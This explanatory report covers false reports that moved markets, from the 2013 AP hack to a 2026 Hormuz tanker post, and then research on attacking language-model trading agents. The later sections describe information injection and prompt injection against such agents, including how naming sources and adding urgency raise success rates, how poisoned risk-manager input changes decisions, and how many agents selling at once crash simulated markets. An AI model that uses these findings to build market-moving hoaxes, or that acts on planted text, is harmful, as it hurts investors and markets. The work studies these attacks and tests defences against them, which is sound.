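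The hackers got in by taking over a victim's telephone number. Eric Council Jr., a 25-year-old from Alabama, did this with a fake identity card he had printed with the victim's details, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General (2025). His co-conspirators then wrote the post and paid him in bitcoin. Login codes sent by text message offer little protection against this method, because they go to the thief.

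The claim would also have been harder to corroborate than the one in 2013. In 2013, reporters inside the White House could tell that no bomb had gone off, but only the SEC could approve the funds, so any other outlet with the story would have been repeating the SEC. A program's best check would have been the agency's own website. The claim was also believable, since traders had long expected the approval.

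In 2013, Larry Tabb told the CFTC's committee that a false report on the Dow Jones feed would hit the market much harder than one on Twitter. An error on 10 October 2017 tested that prediction. Between 9:34 and 9:36 a.m., the Dow Jones newswire carried headlines saying that Google was buying Apple. The company had published them by accident during a technology test, and its chief executive ordered a review, according to Talking Biz News.

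The market's reaction was small. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that Apple's shares rose briefly to $158 before settling at around $156, about 1.3% lower. City A.M. reports in *Dow Jones newswire reports false story on Google buying Apple* that the shares were mostly unmoved. Both accounts could be right if the rise was very brief.

This is weak evidence against Tabb, because the story was absurd. The reported price of $9 billion was about 1% of Apple's value, and Steve Jobs, who died in 2011, had supposedly agreed to the deal in 2010. A program that compared the offer with Apple's share price would have had no reason to buy, while one that bought shares in any company named as a takeover target would have bought at once.

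In March 2026, oil traders reacted to a false post that involved neither a hack nor a failed test. The United States was at war with Iran, and almost all commercial shipping had stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the exit from the Persian Gulf through which about 20% of the world's oil normally passes. Energy secretary Chris Wright's account posted that the Navy had "successfully escorted an oil tanker" through the strait, as NDTV's *US' Claim, Iran's Refusal And A U-Turn* reports. Traders sold oil because an escort would have meant that more of it might soon reach buyers. The White House said that no escort had taken place, and the Energy Department blamed staff for putting the wrong caption on a video. Two days later, Wright took "full ownership" of the error and promised to review the department's posts himself, according to Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous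 Tanker Post* (2026).

Roytburg (2026), in *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House*, reports that US crude fell by up to 19%, but Wright's post can't explain the whole drop. Bloomberg's *US Didn't Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) says that prices "extended declines" after the post, so they were already falling. President Trump had suggested the day before that the war was nearly over. At 1:40 p.m. US crude was about $81 a barrel, 14% below Monday's settlement, the official price at the end of the trading day, according to Argus' *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). It settled on Tuesday at $83.45, down $11.32, according to Business Today (2026).

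Those figures put Monday's settlement at $94.77. A 19% fall from there would have taken the price to about $77, so the market had regained less than $7 of an $18 drop by the day's settlement. In 2013 the S&P 500 recovered fully within minutes. The difference may be that traders in March 2026 had other reasons to expect cheaper oil and no longer knew which official statements to believe. According to Roytburg's headline, the episode cost oil markets $84 million in ten minutes, but that figure is the drop in the value of a single fund that holds oil futures.

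Wright's post would have passed a check of its source, since the account was his and his department had supplied the video. The claim itself was hard to check because most of the oil still getting through the strait was on ships that had switched off their transponders. Public tracking data might therefore not have shown an escorted tanker. Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the post a "pure falsehood", but traders had reason to discount a denial from one side of a war.

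### The Pentagon picture

The fake image of May 2023 showed black smoke rising near a large building and had no official source. The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks* says it first appeared on Facebook and was possibly the first AI-generated image to move the market.

The fake image of a Pentagon explosion was online for well over an hour before share prices reacted. Saliba (2023), in *How verified accounts helped make fake images of a Pentagon explosion*, found a Twitter post of it from about 8:42 a.m., before the US share market opened at 9:30. According to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*, an account called @Deltaone shared the claim at 10:06, and the market had dropped 0.26% by 10:10.

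A program that searched all of Twitter for "explosion" and "Pentagon" could have sold 84 minutes earlier, when index futures were already trading. Either few such programs were running or, more likely, those running ignored accounts with no reputation. Similarly, United Airlines' shares barely moved in 2008 until the old story appeared on a screen that traders relied on.

Reports differ slightly on the size of the fall. An AP article in the Dumas Clarion gives 0.3% for the S&P 500 and adds that US government bonds and gold briefly rose, as they had in 2013. Anadolu Agency's *Fake image of Pentagon blast sparks US stock market panic* (2023) gives 0.15%, perhaps measured from the previous close, and says that the index was positive again by 10:11. The local fire department denied the report of a blast on Twitter.

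The picture probably mattered more to people than to programs. One widely shared caption began "Large explosion near the Pentagon complex", and a program that scored those words would have rated them strongly negative with or without an image. A person might have taken the picture as eyewitness evidence. Fake pictures also weaken a check described earlier, in which a program looks for posts from people near the supposed event, because an attacker can now fabricate what those people saw.

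Verification badges added to the confusion. CNN's *‘Verified’ Twitter accounts share fake image of ‘explosion’ near Pentagon, causing confusion* (2023) reported that several accounts with blue check marks had shared the image, including one that falsely claimed a link to Bloomberg News. Twitter had recently started selling the badge, so it no longer proved who owned an account. A trading program that still gave verified accounts extra weight would have given it to anyone who had paid for a badge.

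Established outlets also shared the image. RT, a Russian state news organisation with more than three million followers, tweeted about "reports of an explosion", according to an AP article in Dogwood, and later deleted the tweet. The Standard reports that the financial site ZeroHedge spread the image too.

### The tariff rumour

The largest move in share prices caused by a false report came on 7 April 2025, when prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, had told Fox News that more than 50 countries were negotiating with the president. AP's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025) says that the origin of the false report of a tariff pause was unclear, but that somebody had apparently misinterpreted Hassett's comments.

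About two hours after the interview, an X account with 800 followers posted that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. This was the earliest version Euronews (2025) found, and dozens of other accounts reshared the claim. Traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at around 10:12 a.m., according to Michigan Public (2025). About a minute later, the claim appeared on an account called Walter Bloomberg, which has more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News.

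The financial television channel CNBC picked it up next. WTTW's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) quotes the anchor Carl Quintanilla as saying "I think we can go with this headline". A colleague added that they were still trying to find the source, but less than a minute later CNBC showed the claim in an on-screen banner. By 10:19 Reuters had sent an alert citing CNBC.

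Fortune (2025) reports that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain. The Journal gave the swing in dollars in its headline, "How one tweet sent the US stock market on a $2.4 trillion rollercoaster." Like the $136 billion figure from 2013, the $2.4 trillion is a change in paper value.

Programs that looked for a second source would have found both CNBC and Reuters reporting the pause by 10:19, but Reuters had taken the report from CNBC, which had taken it from X. A firm that avoided social media and read only Reuters would probably have received the false report as well.

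The broadcasters were also reacting to prices. According to Poynter, a journalism institute, a CNBC spokesperson told NBC News that the channel had aired unconfirmed information while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". Shares rose, journalists looked for the reason, and they reported a rumour that gave other traders a reason to buy. This is the loop between prices and headlines described earlier, with people involved at every documented stage.

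The correction took longer than in 2013. AP says the confusion lasted less than half an hour, while Fortune says the White House issued its denial an hour after the first post. AP's figure is more consistent with PolitiFact's finding that CNBC corrected the report on air within about 20 minutes of first mentioning it. Reuters withdrew its alert at 12:28 p.m.

One reason for the delay is that a claim about what the president is considering, unlike an explosion, has no witnesses. For the same reason, a program could have inferred very little from other outlets' silence.

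The rumour was also close to what happened two days later, on 9 April, when Trump announced a 90-day pause on many of the tariffs for most countries other than China. The fake SEC post came true within a day. Both hoaxes described something that traders already thought might happen, and as calculated earlier, a report needs only a moderate chance of being true for an immediate trade to be profitable. The market-wide circuit breaker could not have interrupted the surge, because it applies only to falls.

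### How much the programs did

The evidence that trading programs acted on these reports is guesswork. Gizmodo called the brief rise in Apple's shares "likely due to automatic trading algorithms", and PYMNTS suggested the same. A commentator quoted by TRT World said that trading machines had picked up on the Pentagon image. They inferred this from the speed of the moves or the foolishness of the story, as many people had in 2013.

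According to a description quoted by Poynter, shares surged by 8% "in seconds" on the tariff rumour. A jump that fast would suggest that programs were trading, but it would not show whether they had read the rumour or were following prices. The cheering on the exchange floor shows that people believed the report, and some of them presumably bought.

Computers do most of the trading in US shares and futures, so programs must have taken part in all these moves except possibly bitcoin's, which the trading figures given earlier don't cover. A rise of 7% was easily large enough for momentum programs to respond to. The case that programs amplified the effect of false news is therefore stronger than the case that they started any of these moves.

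Private investors have since begun letting language models control trading accounts. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who taught Anthropic's model Claude his approach to risk and let it trade $100,000 of pretend money. Claude avoided one bad purchase of Nvidia shares in its first week but lost money on several other trades. After Nesler pushed it toward riskier trades, it returned about 7% in 30 days, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500.

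There seems to be no well-documented case of such an agent trading on a false report. This is only mildly reassuring, because many of these agents are new, some trade with pretend money, and an owner who loses a few hundred dollars has little reason to work out which post caused the loss. Researchers have instead tested the risk in simulated markets.

AI agents can also expose false claims. The same article describes a post, viewed 4.7 million times, that claimed a 5,860% return in two days on the betting site Polymarket. Another account, run by an AI agent, explained that the return was impossible.

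### False reports that moved nothing

The table includes only cases in which a price moved and a journalist noticed. Most false posts about markets probably move no price and get no coverage. In September 2026 a pseudonymous crypto trader claimed on X to have bought a controlling stake in a Nasdaq-listed company, and the post drew more than 800,000 views. The episode is on record only because Protos debunked it. Its article, *Secret memecoin Nasdaq takeover has a math problem*, found that no company matched his description, so there was no share price to move.

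The table shows that these events recur, but not how likely a false report is to move prices, because nobody knows how many reports failed to do so. If 1,000 false reports about large markets circulated each year and two moved prices, the chance for any one report would be 0.2%, but a list of only those two would make false reports seem far more effective.

The list also omits some cases. RavenPack's scoring errors moved share prices for 30 seconds at a time, and no newspaper reported them. Julian (2026), in *Disinformation*, adds two others. Shares in Signal Advance soared in 2021 because buyers confused it with the messaging app Signal, and a fake press release about a partnership with Walmart briefly lifted the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin. Julian dates the Litecoin hoax to 2020, but the news report he links to is from September 2021.

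In February 2026 Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI had pushed unemployment above 10%. PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* says the essay contributed to an estimated $300 billion sell-off the next day. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman wrote that it might have played a role in an 800-point fall in the Dow, but warned that it is always hard to know why markets move on a given day. The essay was openly fictional, so it was not a false report and there was nothing to correct. A program that scored the essay's sentences for sentiment without recognising the fiction could still have counted them as bad news.

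## Language models that read news and trade

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, would probably have identified the Citrini essay as fiction. Unlike a keyword program, it processes whole passages, so it can handle negation and distinguish a rumour from an official announcement.

A language-model trading agent passes market data and text to such a model and turns the reply into an order. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe it as a function:

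π(m, x) = (action, quantity, profit target, stop-loss)

Here *m* is a snapshot of the market and *x* is any text the agent receives. The agent can buy, sell or hold, so it has about as few possible actions as a keyword program. The developer of a keyword program chooses which words count and can list them, but nobody has such a list for a language model, whose response to a new sentence comes from its training on vast amounts of text.

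Language models are also slower. In a paper from the previous month, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), the same two computer scientists timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several models act as analysts, risk managers and a trader. It typically took more than 240 seconds to decide. If such an agent had started when the false AP tweet appeared, it would have placed its order at about 1:11:50, almost two minutes after the first clear denial. Unless it checked the news again before ordering, it could have sold on a report already known to be false. An agent that sends a single query to a small model is much faster.

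An agent may also be able to do more than its purpose suggests. The researchers examined the published code of seven academic trading agents. None could send an order until someone connected it to a broker, but two ran code written by the model on the operator's computer without isolating it from the rest of the machine. The model also read news and social media posts, so text planted there could in principle harm the computer as well as cause a bad trade.

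### Trading agents for private investors

In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began testing Agentic Trading, which lets customers connect another company's AI agent to their accounts. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which agents call outside tools. Robinhood reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September, according to Wang and Saxena's September paper. Interactive Brokers and Public.com have introduced similar products. Interactive Brokers described its version as "controlled by the client", which suggests that a person has more say over each trade.

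On Robinhood the customer supplies the agent. The broker can limit the orders, but it doesn't choose what the agent reads or what other tools it has.

In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether the agents might all trade the same way at once. Around the same time, the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could set off a market meltdown.

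### False news against planted instructions

An attacker can try to manipulate an agent by planting instructions in the text it reads, such as to ignore its owner's rules. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In information injection, the attacker plants false evidence instead of instructions. The false AP tweet was an early example of information injection.

Wang and Saxena assumed a weak attacker who could only post on public channels. This attacker didn't know the agent's instructions or model, couldn't take over a news agency's account and had no money to trade with.

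The agent was about 130 lines of code around GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to follow price trends. For each of 15 US stocks, it received recent prices, technical indicators (figures that traders calculate from past prices), its current holdings and some news. The researchers recorded its decision, added one fabricated item to the news and asked again:

success rate = runs in which the action or the number of shares changed ÷ all runs

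They also repeated the unattacked test 150 times and the decision never changed, so random variation can't explain the results.

| What the attacker added | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A false report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Fake technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim that seemed to come from several sources | 61.6% |
| A misleading selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claims about investors' mood | 50.7% |
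| All fabricated news (3,750 runs) | 61.7% |
| All planted instructions (3,000 runs) | 13.8% |

Two short false reports about company executives changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. The researchers attribute this to the agent's instructions to trade on news, which let it act on false news without breaking any rule. Planted instructions, by contrast, conflicted with the ones it already had.

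The gap is somewhat smaller than it looks, because a quarter of the planted-instruction runs tried to misuse the agent's tools, and this agent had none. Without those runs, the success rate for planted instructions is 16.2%, and fabricated news was 3.8 times as effective as planted instructions instead of 4.5 times.

Success here means any change in the decision, including one the attacker didn't want. In a separate test of 990 runs with false reports of 22 kinds of event, the decision changed in 543 runs. In 474 of those, about 48% of all runs, it changed in the direction the attacker intended. False good news usually worked better than false bad news. A report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions and a report of weak earnings changed 22%, probably because the agent mostly had no shares to sell.

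### Names and urgency in the text

The researchers then reworded some of the most effective items. When they removed either the named source or the signs of urgency from one false report but left its claim unchanged, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Presenting a claim as unconfirmed cut success by 60–80%.

The keyword program in the earlier example weighted posts by the account they came from, so an attacker had to steal AP's account to exploit its weight. This agent responded to a source's name inside the text, where anyone can type it.

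However, the fall from 100% to 0% was measured on one false report about one stock, with five runs per version. Wang and Saxena also cite a study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference. The result is a good reason to test other agents for the same weakness, but it doesn't show that they all have it.

The agent did check which company a report was about. When the researchers showed it a false report about a different company, its decision changed only 7% of the time.

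The most effective false reports still succeeded every time when Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines. The added headlines were general market commentary repeated from a list of 12, and none contradicted the false report, as a denial would. Wang and Saxena left testing contradictory headlines for later work.

### What the agent was about to do

The same fake item could succeed or fail depending on what the agent would have done without it. The agent would have held ten of the stocks, and fabricated news changed 68% of those decisions. It would have bought the other five, and fabricated news changed 48% of those decisions. Fake technical indicators changed 91% of the hold decisions but only 12% of the buy decisions, where the agent's real indicators already supported buying.

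The rate also depended on how aggressively the owner had set the agent to trade. In a test on five stocks, it was 70% on the aggressive setting, 55% on the middle one and 28% on the conservative one.

When the agent already owned a stock, false news never changed its decision, because the agent sold everything it owned even when nobody attacked it. This result is therefore not evidence that it can resist the attack. Few investors would want an agent that always sells, and this behavior shows how much the percentages depend on the way one small program trades.

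An attacker who uses false news to steer an agent's trades doesn't always lose the owner money, because the result depends on how prices move. Wang and Saxena replayed two months of prices for six stocks, giving the agent $10,000 and letting it borrow another $10,000. A single false report made little difference. Under a repeated campaign of false good news, each purchase used about $16,000 of the $20,000 available. The owner ended $1,309 ahead of an unattacked agent on average because prices rose, with more than half of that gain coming from Micron. A campaign of false bad news left the owner $309 behind.

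### Larger and newer models

The researchers gave five of the most effective items to two more capable OpenAI models, using five stocks and three runs each.

| Model | False report of an event | Fake indicators | All five items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 60% | 45% |

Wang and Saxena conclude that GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, is no better protected than GPT-4o. The averages support this, but GPT-5 was less than half as likely as GPT-4o to act on the false event reports, the most effective kind. It did not act on them for the two stocks where it had no position. With so few stocks, it is hard to know how much weight to give either result.

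In the main tests, the researchers labelled each fabricated item as adversarial. They later removed the label and placed the items among ordinary headlines. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had ignored every labelled item, but 46% of its decisions changed when the label was gone. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 34% to 60%, while the rates for two other models hardly changed. The main results therefore probably understate the danger to some agents.

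By October 2026, none of these models was among the most advanced, and TradingAgents already used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol by default. The September paper tested three newer models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each held 300 shares in a large US company and received the false AP tweet, with "the President" in place of Barack Obama's name. DeepSeek's model sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%. Luna almost always kept its shares, and nearly all of its replies said that the report needed confirmation.

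When the researchers restored Obama's name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases. Most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Gemini had apparently learned about the AP tweet crash in training, which would not help it recognize a new hoax.

Luna didn't consistently ask for confirmation. When the researchers replayed a fake press release from 2000 that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes, all three models sold every time. Luna also sold in 77% of cases after an invented, unsourced report of an SEC investigation.

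### Several agents working together

Many designs divide the work among several models in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements against a single agent on eight stocks.

| Arrangement | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst, then a risk reviewer, then a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts, then a model that combines their views, then a trader | 9% |
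| Three analysts who debate before a trader decides | 74% |

In the debate, the analysts repeated the false claim to one another until they seemed to agree, and the trader acted on that agreement. Their agreement did not corroborate the claim, because they had all read the same feed. When one model combined the analysts' views first, the trader received a cautious summary and usually did nothing. Even then, the false story appeared in at least one analyst's or reviewer's output every time.

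The researchers did not test whether the best setup would act on a true report of the same kind. A model that tones down a false report of a scandal would presumably tone down a true one too.

Other studies also found that the arrangement of agents matters, but they do not agree on a safe one. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that a team with two coordinators lost much less than a single agent when attackers added misleading social media posts. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four arrangements and found none that was safe in all conditions. Majority voting helped only while enough unaffected agents agreed. When attackers could tamper with the input to the risk manager, which made the final decision, they got the result they wanted in more than 95% of the decisions they tried to change.

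### Other attacks on trading models

Attacks on models that trade on text predate trading agents. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes how simulated attacks on stock-prediction models cost a hypothetical $10,000 portfolio an extra $3,200. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate in attacking financial language models by altering text without changing its meaning.

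Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways that people can't see but that a model still reads. They tried nine models, one at a time, in a trading system that combined price forecasts with the tone of the news. Wang and Saxena report that one day of altered headlines lowered the annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Rizvani and colleagues told the owners of trading platforms about the problem.

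Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, built a system that makes small changes to real news and learns which changes work from a trading agent's reactions. The system altered 26.67% of a bitcoin-trading agent's decisions, and 69% of the news the agent retrieved was false. The system could also alter the agent's instructions, which someone who only posts in public could not do.

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced the news about selected US stocks with invented stories. An agent that chose its own information and strategy traded much worse, while one that followed fixed steps returned 5.83%, close to its result without the attack.

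The studies count success differently, so a higher percentage does not always mean a more effective attack.

| Study | Attacker's access to the news | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | One public post | 61.7% of decisions changed |
| *AutoRedTrader* | False items among real news | 26.67% of decisions changed |
| Na and colleagues | 10% of articles replaced | 19–22% of decisions moved to the attacker's chosen action |

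Na and colleagues left out days on which the agent would have made the attacker's chosen trade anyway, and they counted only switches to that trade. Their results on planted instructions also differ from Wang and Saxena's. In Na and colleagues' tests, instructions hidden in social media posts succeeded in 24–30% of cases, slightly more often than false news, although the difference could be due to chance. Wang and Saxena's finding that false news works far better than planted instructions may therefore apply only to some agents.

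Na and colleagues also found that tampering with the risk manager's input changed more decisions than any other attack, about 97% of those it targeted, but the median change in the portfolio's value was zero.

### From changed decisions to falling prices

None of these percentages measures an effect on market prices. The agent in Wang and Saxena's October study traded against historical prices, which don't react to its orders. Their September paper had partly addressed this limitation with a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made the same choices as the three models tested.

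The simulation had one share, always worth $100. Some traders bought whenever the price was lower, at a rate of 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap. The price therefore stops falling roughly when they buy as fast as others sell:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80

Someone who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the formula gives a fall of $2.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. Four hundred agents with 300 shares each hold the same total, but after a false headline they sell within about four minutes, or 500 shares a second. At that rate the formula gives a fall of about $6. The simulated fall was about 9.6%, presumably because the orders arrived unevenly and the simulation made prices more sensitive once they were moving fast.

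In simulations with 100 agents that traded like DeepSeek's model, the price fell by 5% or more in 2% of runs. That share rose to 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300 or more. The exchanges' price bands never paused trading in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the average price that the bands follow was also falling.

In a simulated crash about the size of the one in 2010, 400 of these agents also deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3% without reading any false news. Agents based on Luna made no difference, because Luna never sold on price changes alone.

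These numbers depend on the design of the simulation. The simulated buyers always knew the right price and never withdrew, whereas market makers did withdraw in 2013. The agents all decided once every four minutes, so their sales may have been closer together than those of real agents would be. When each agent had its own interval of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 did so in 97%. Busier markets need more agents to crash. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough, which is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and use the same model.

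### Which defences helped

The September simulation also tested three controls outside the language model. The table shows the average largest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | After a false headline | In a crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Freeze orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Halt any agent that has lost 3% | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Require a second source for a headline | 0.1% | 17.3% |
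| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |

Checking a second source almost eliminated the effect of the false headline but did not reduce selling triggered by prices. The check also had to work for nearly all of the 400 agents. When it failed for half of them, for example because another outlet had copied the story, the market still crashed in 88% of runs.

The freeze stopped new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without waiting for a model to reply. It triggered unnecessarily about 0.6 times an hour in a calm market with 400 DeepSeek agents.

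The loss limit worked because it stopped the agent from trading but did not sell its shares. When the researchers replaced it with a stop-loss order at the same 3%, prices fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, as each round of sales triggered the next.

Few developers seem to have built such controls. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs, and none described both recording the source of a news item and requiring a second source to confirm it. None of the seven designs with published code had a stop-loss or position limit that worked independently of the model. The papers might omit controls that the running systems have, and some of the review's ratings were matters of judgement.

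Most checks of the sender's name would have missed the four real hoaxes in the September tests, because the hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service.

A filter that examines only the wording can't always tell a true report of an arrest from a false one, because the two can be identical. Wang and Saxena suggest limiting how much an agent can trade on an unconfirmed item, so that a false report causes a smaller trade, but they haven't measured how well this works. *AutoRedTrader* found that giving an agent a structured summary of past prices made it harder to mislead. That should help against a false claim about a trend, but past prices can't disprove a report of something that happened a minute ago.

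An owner could also stop the agent from reading news. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a test of trading agents on past data, found that the agents earned as much without headlines as with them. Most of the price move after a headline was over within an hour. A feed that delivered headlines within minutes might make news worth reading, but it would leave the agent less time to look for a second source.
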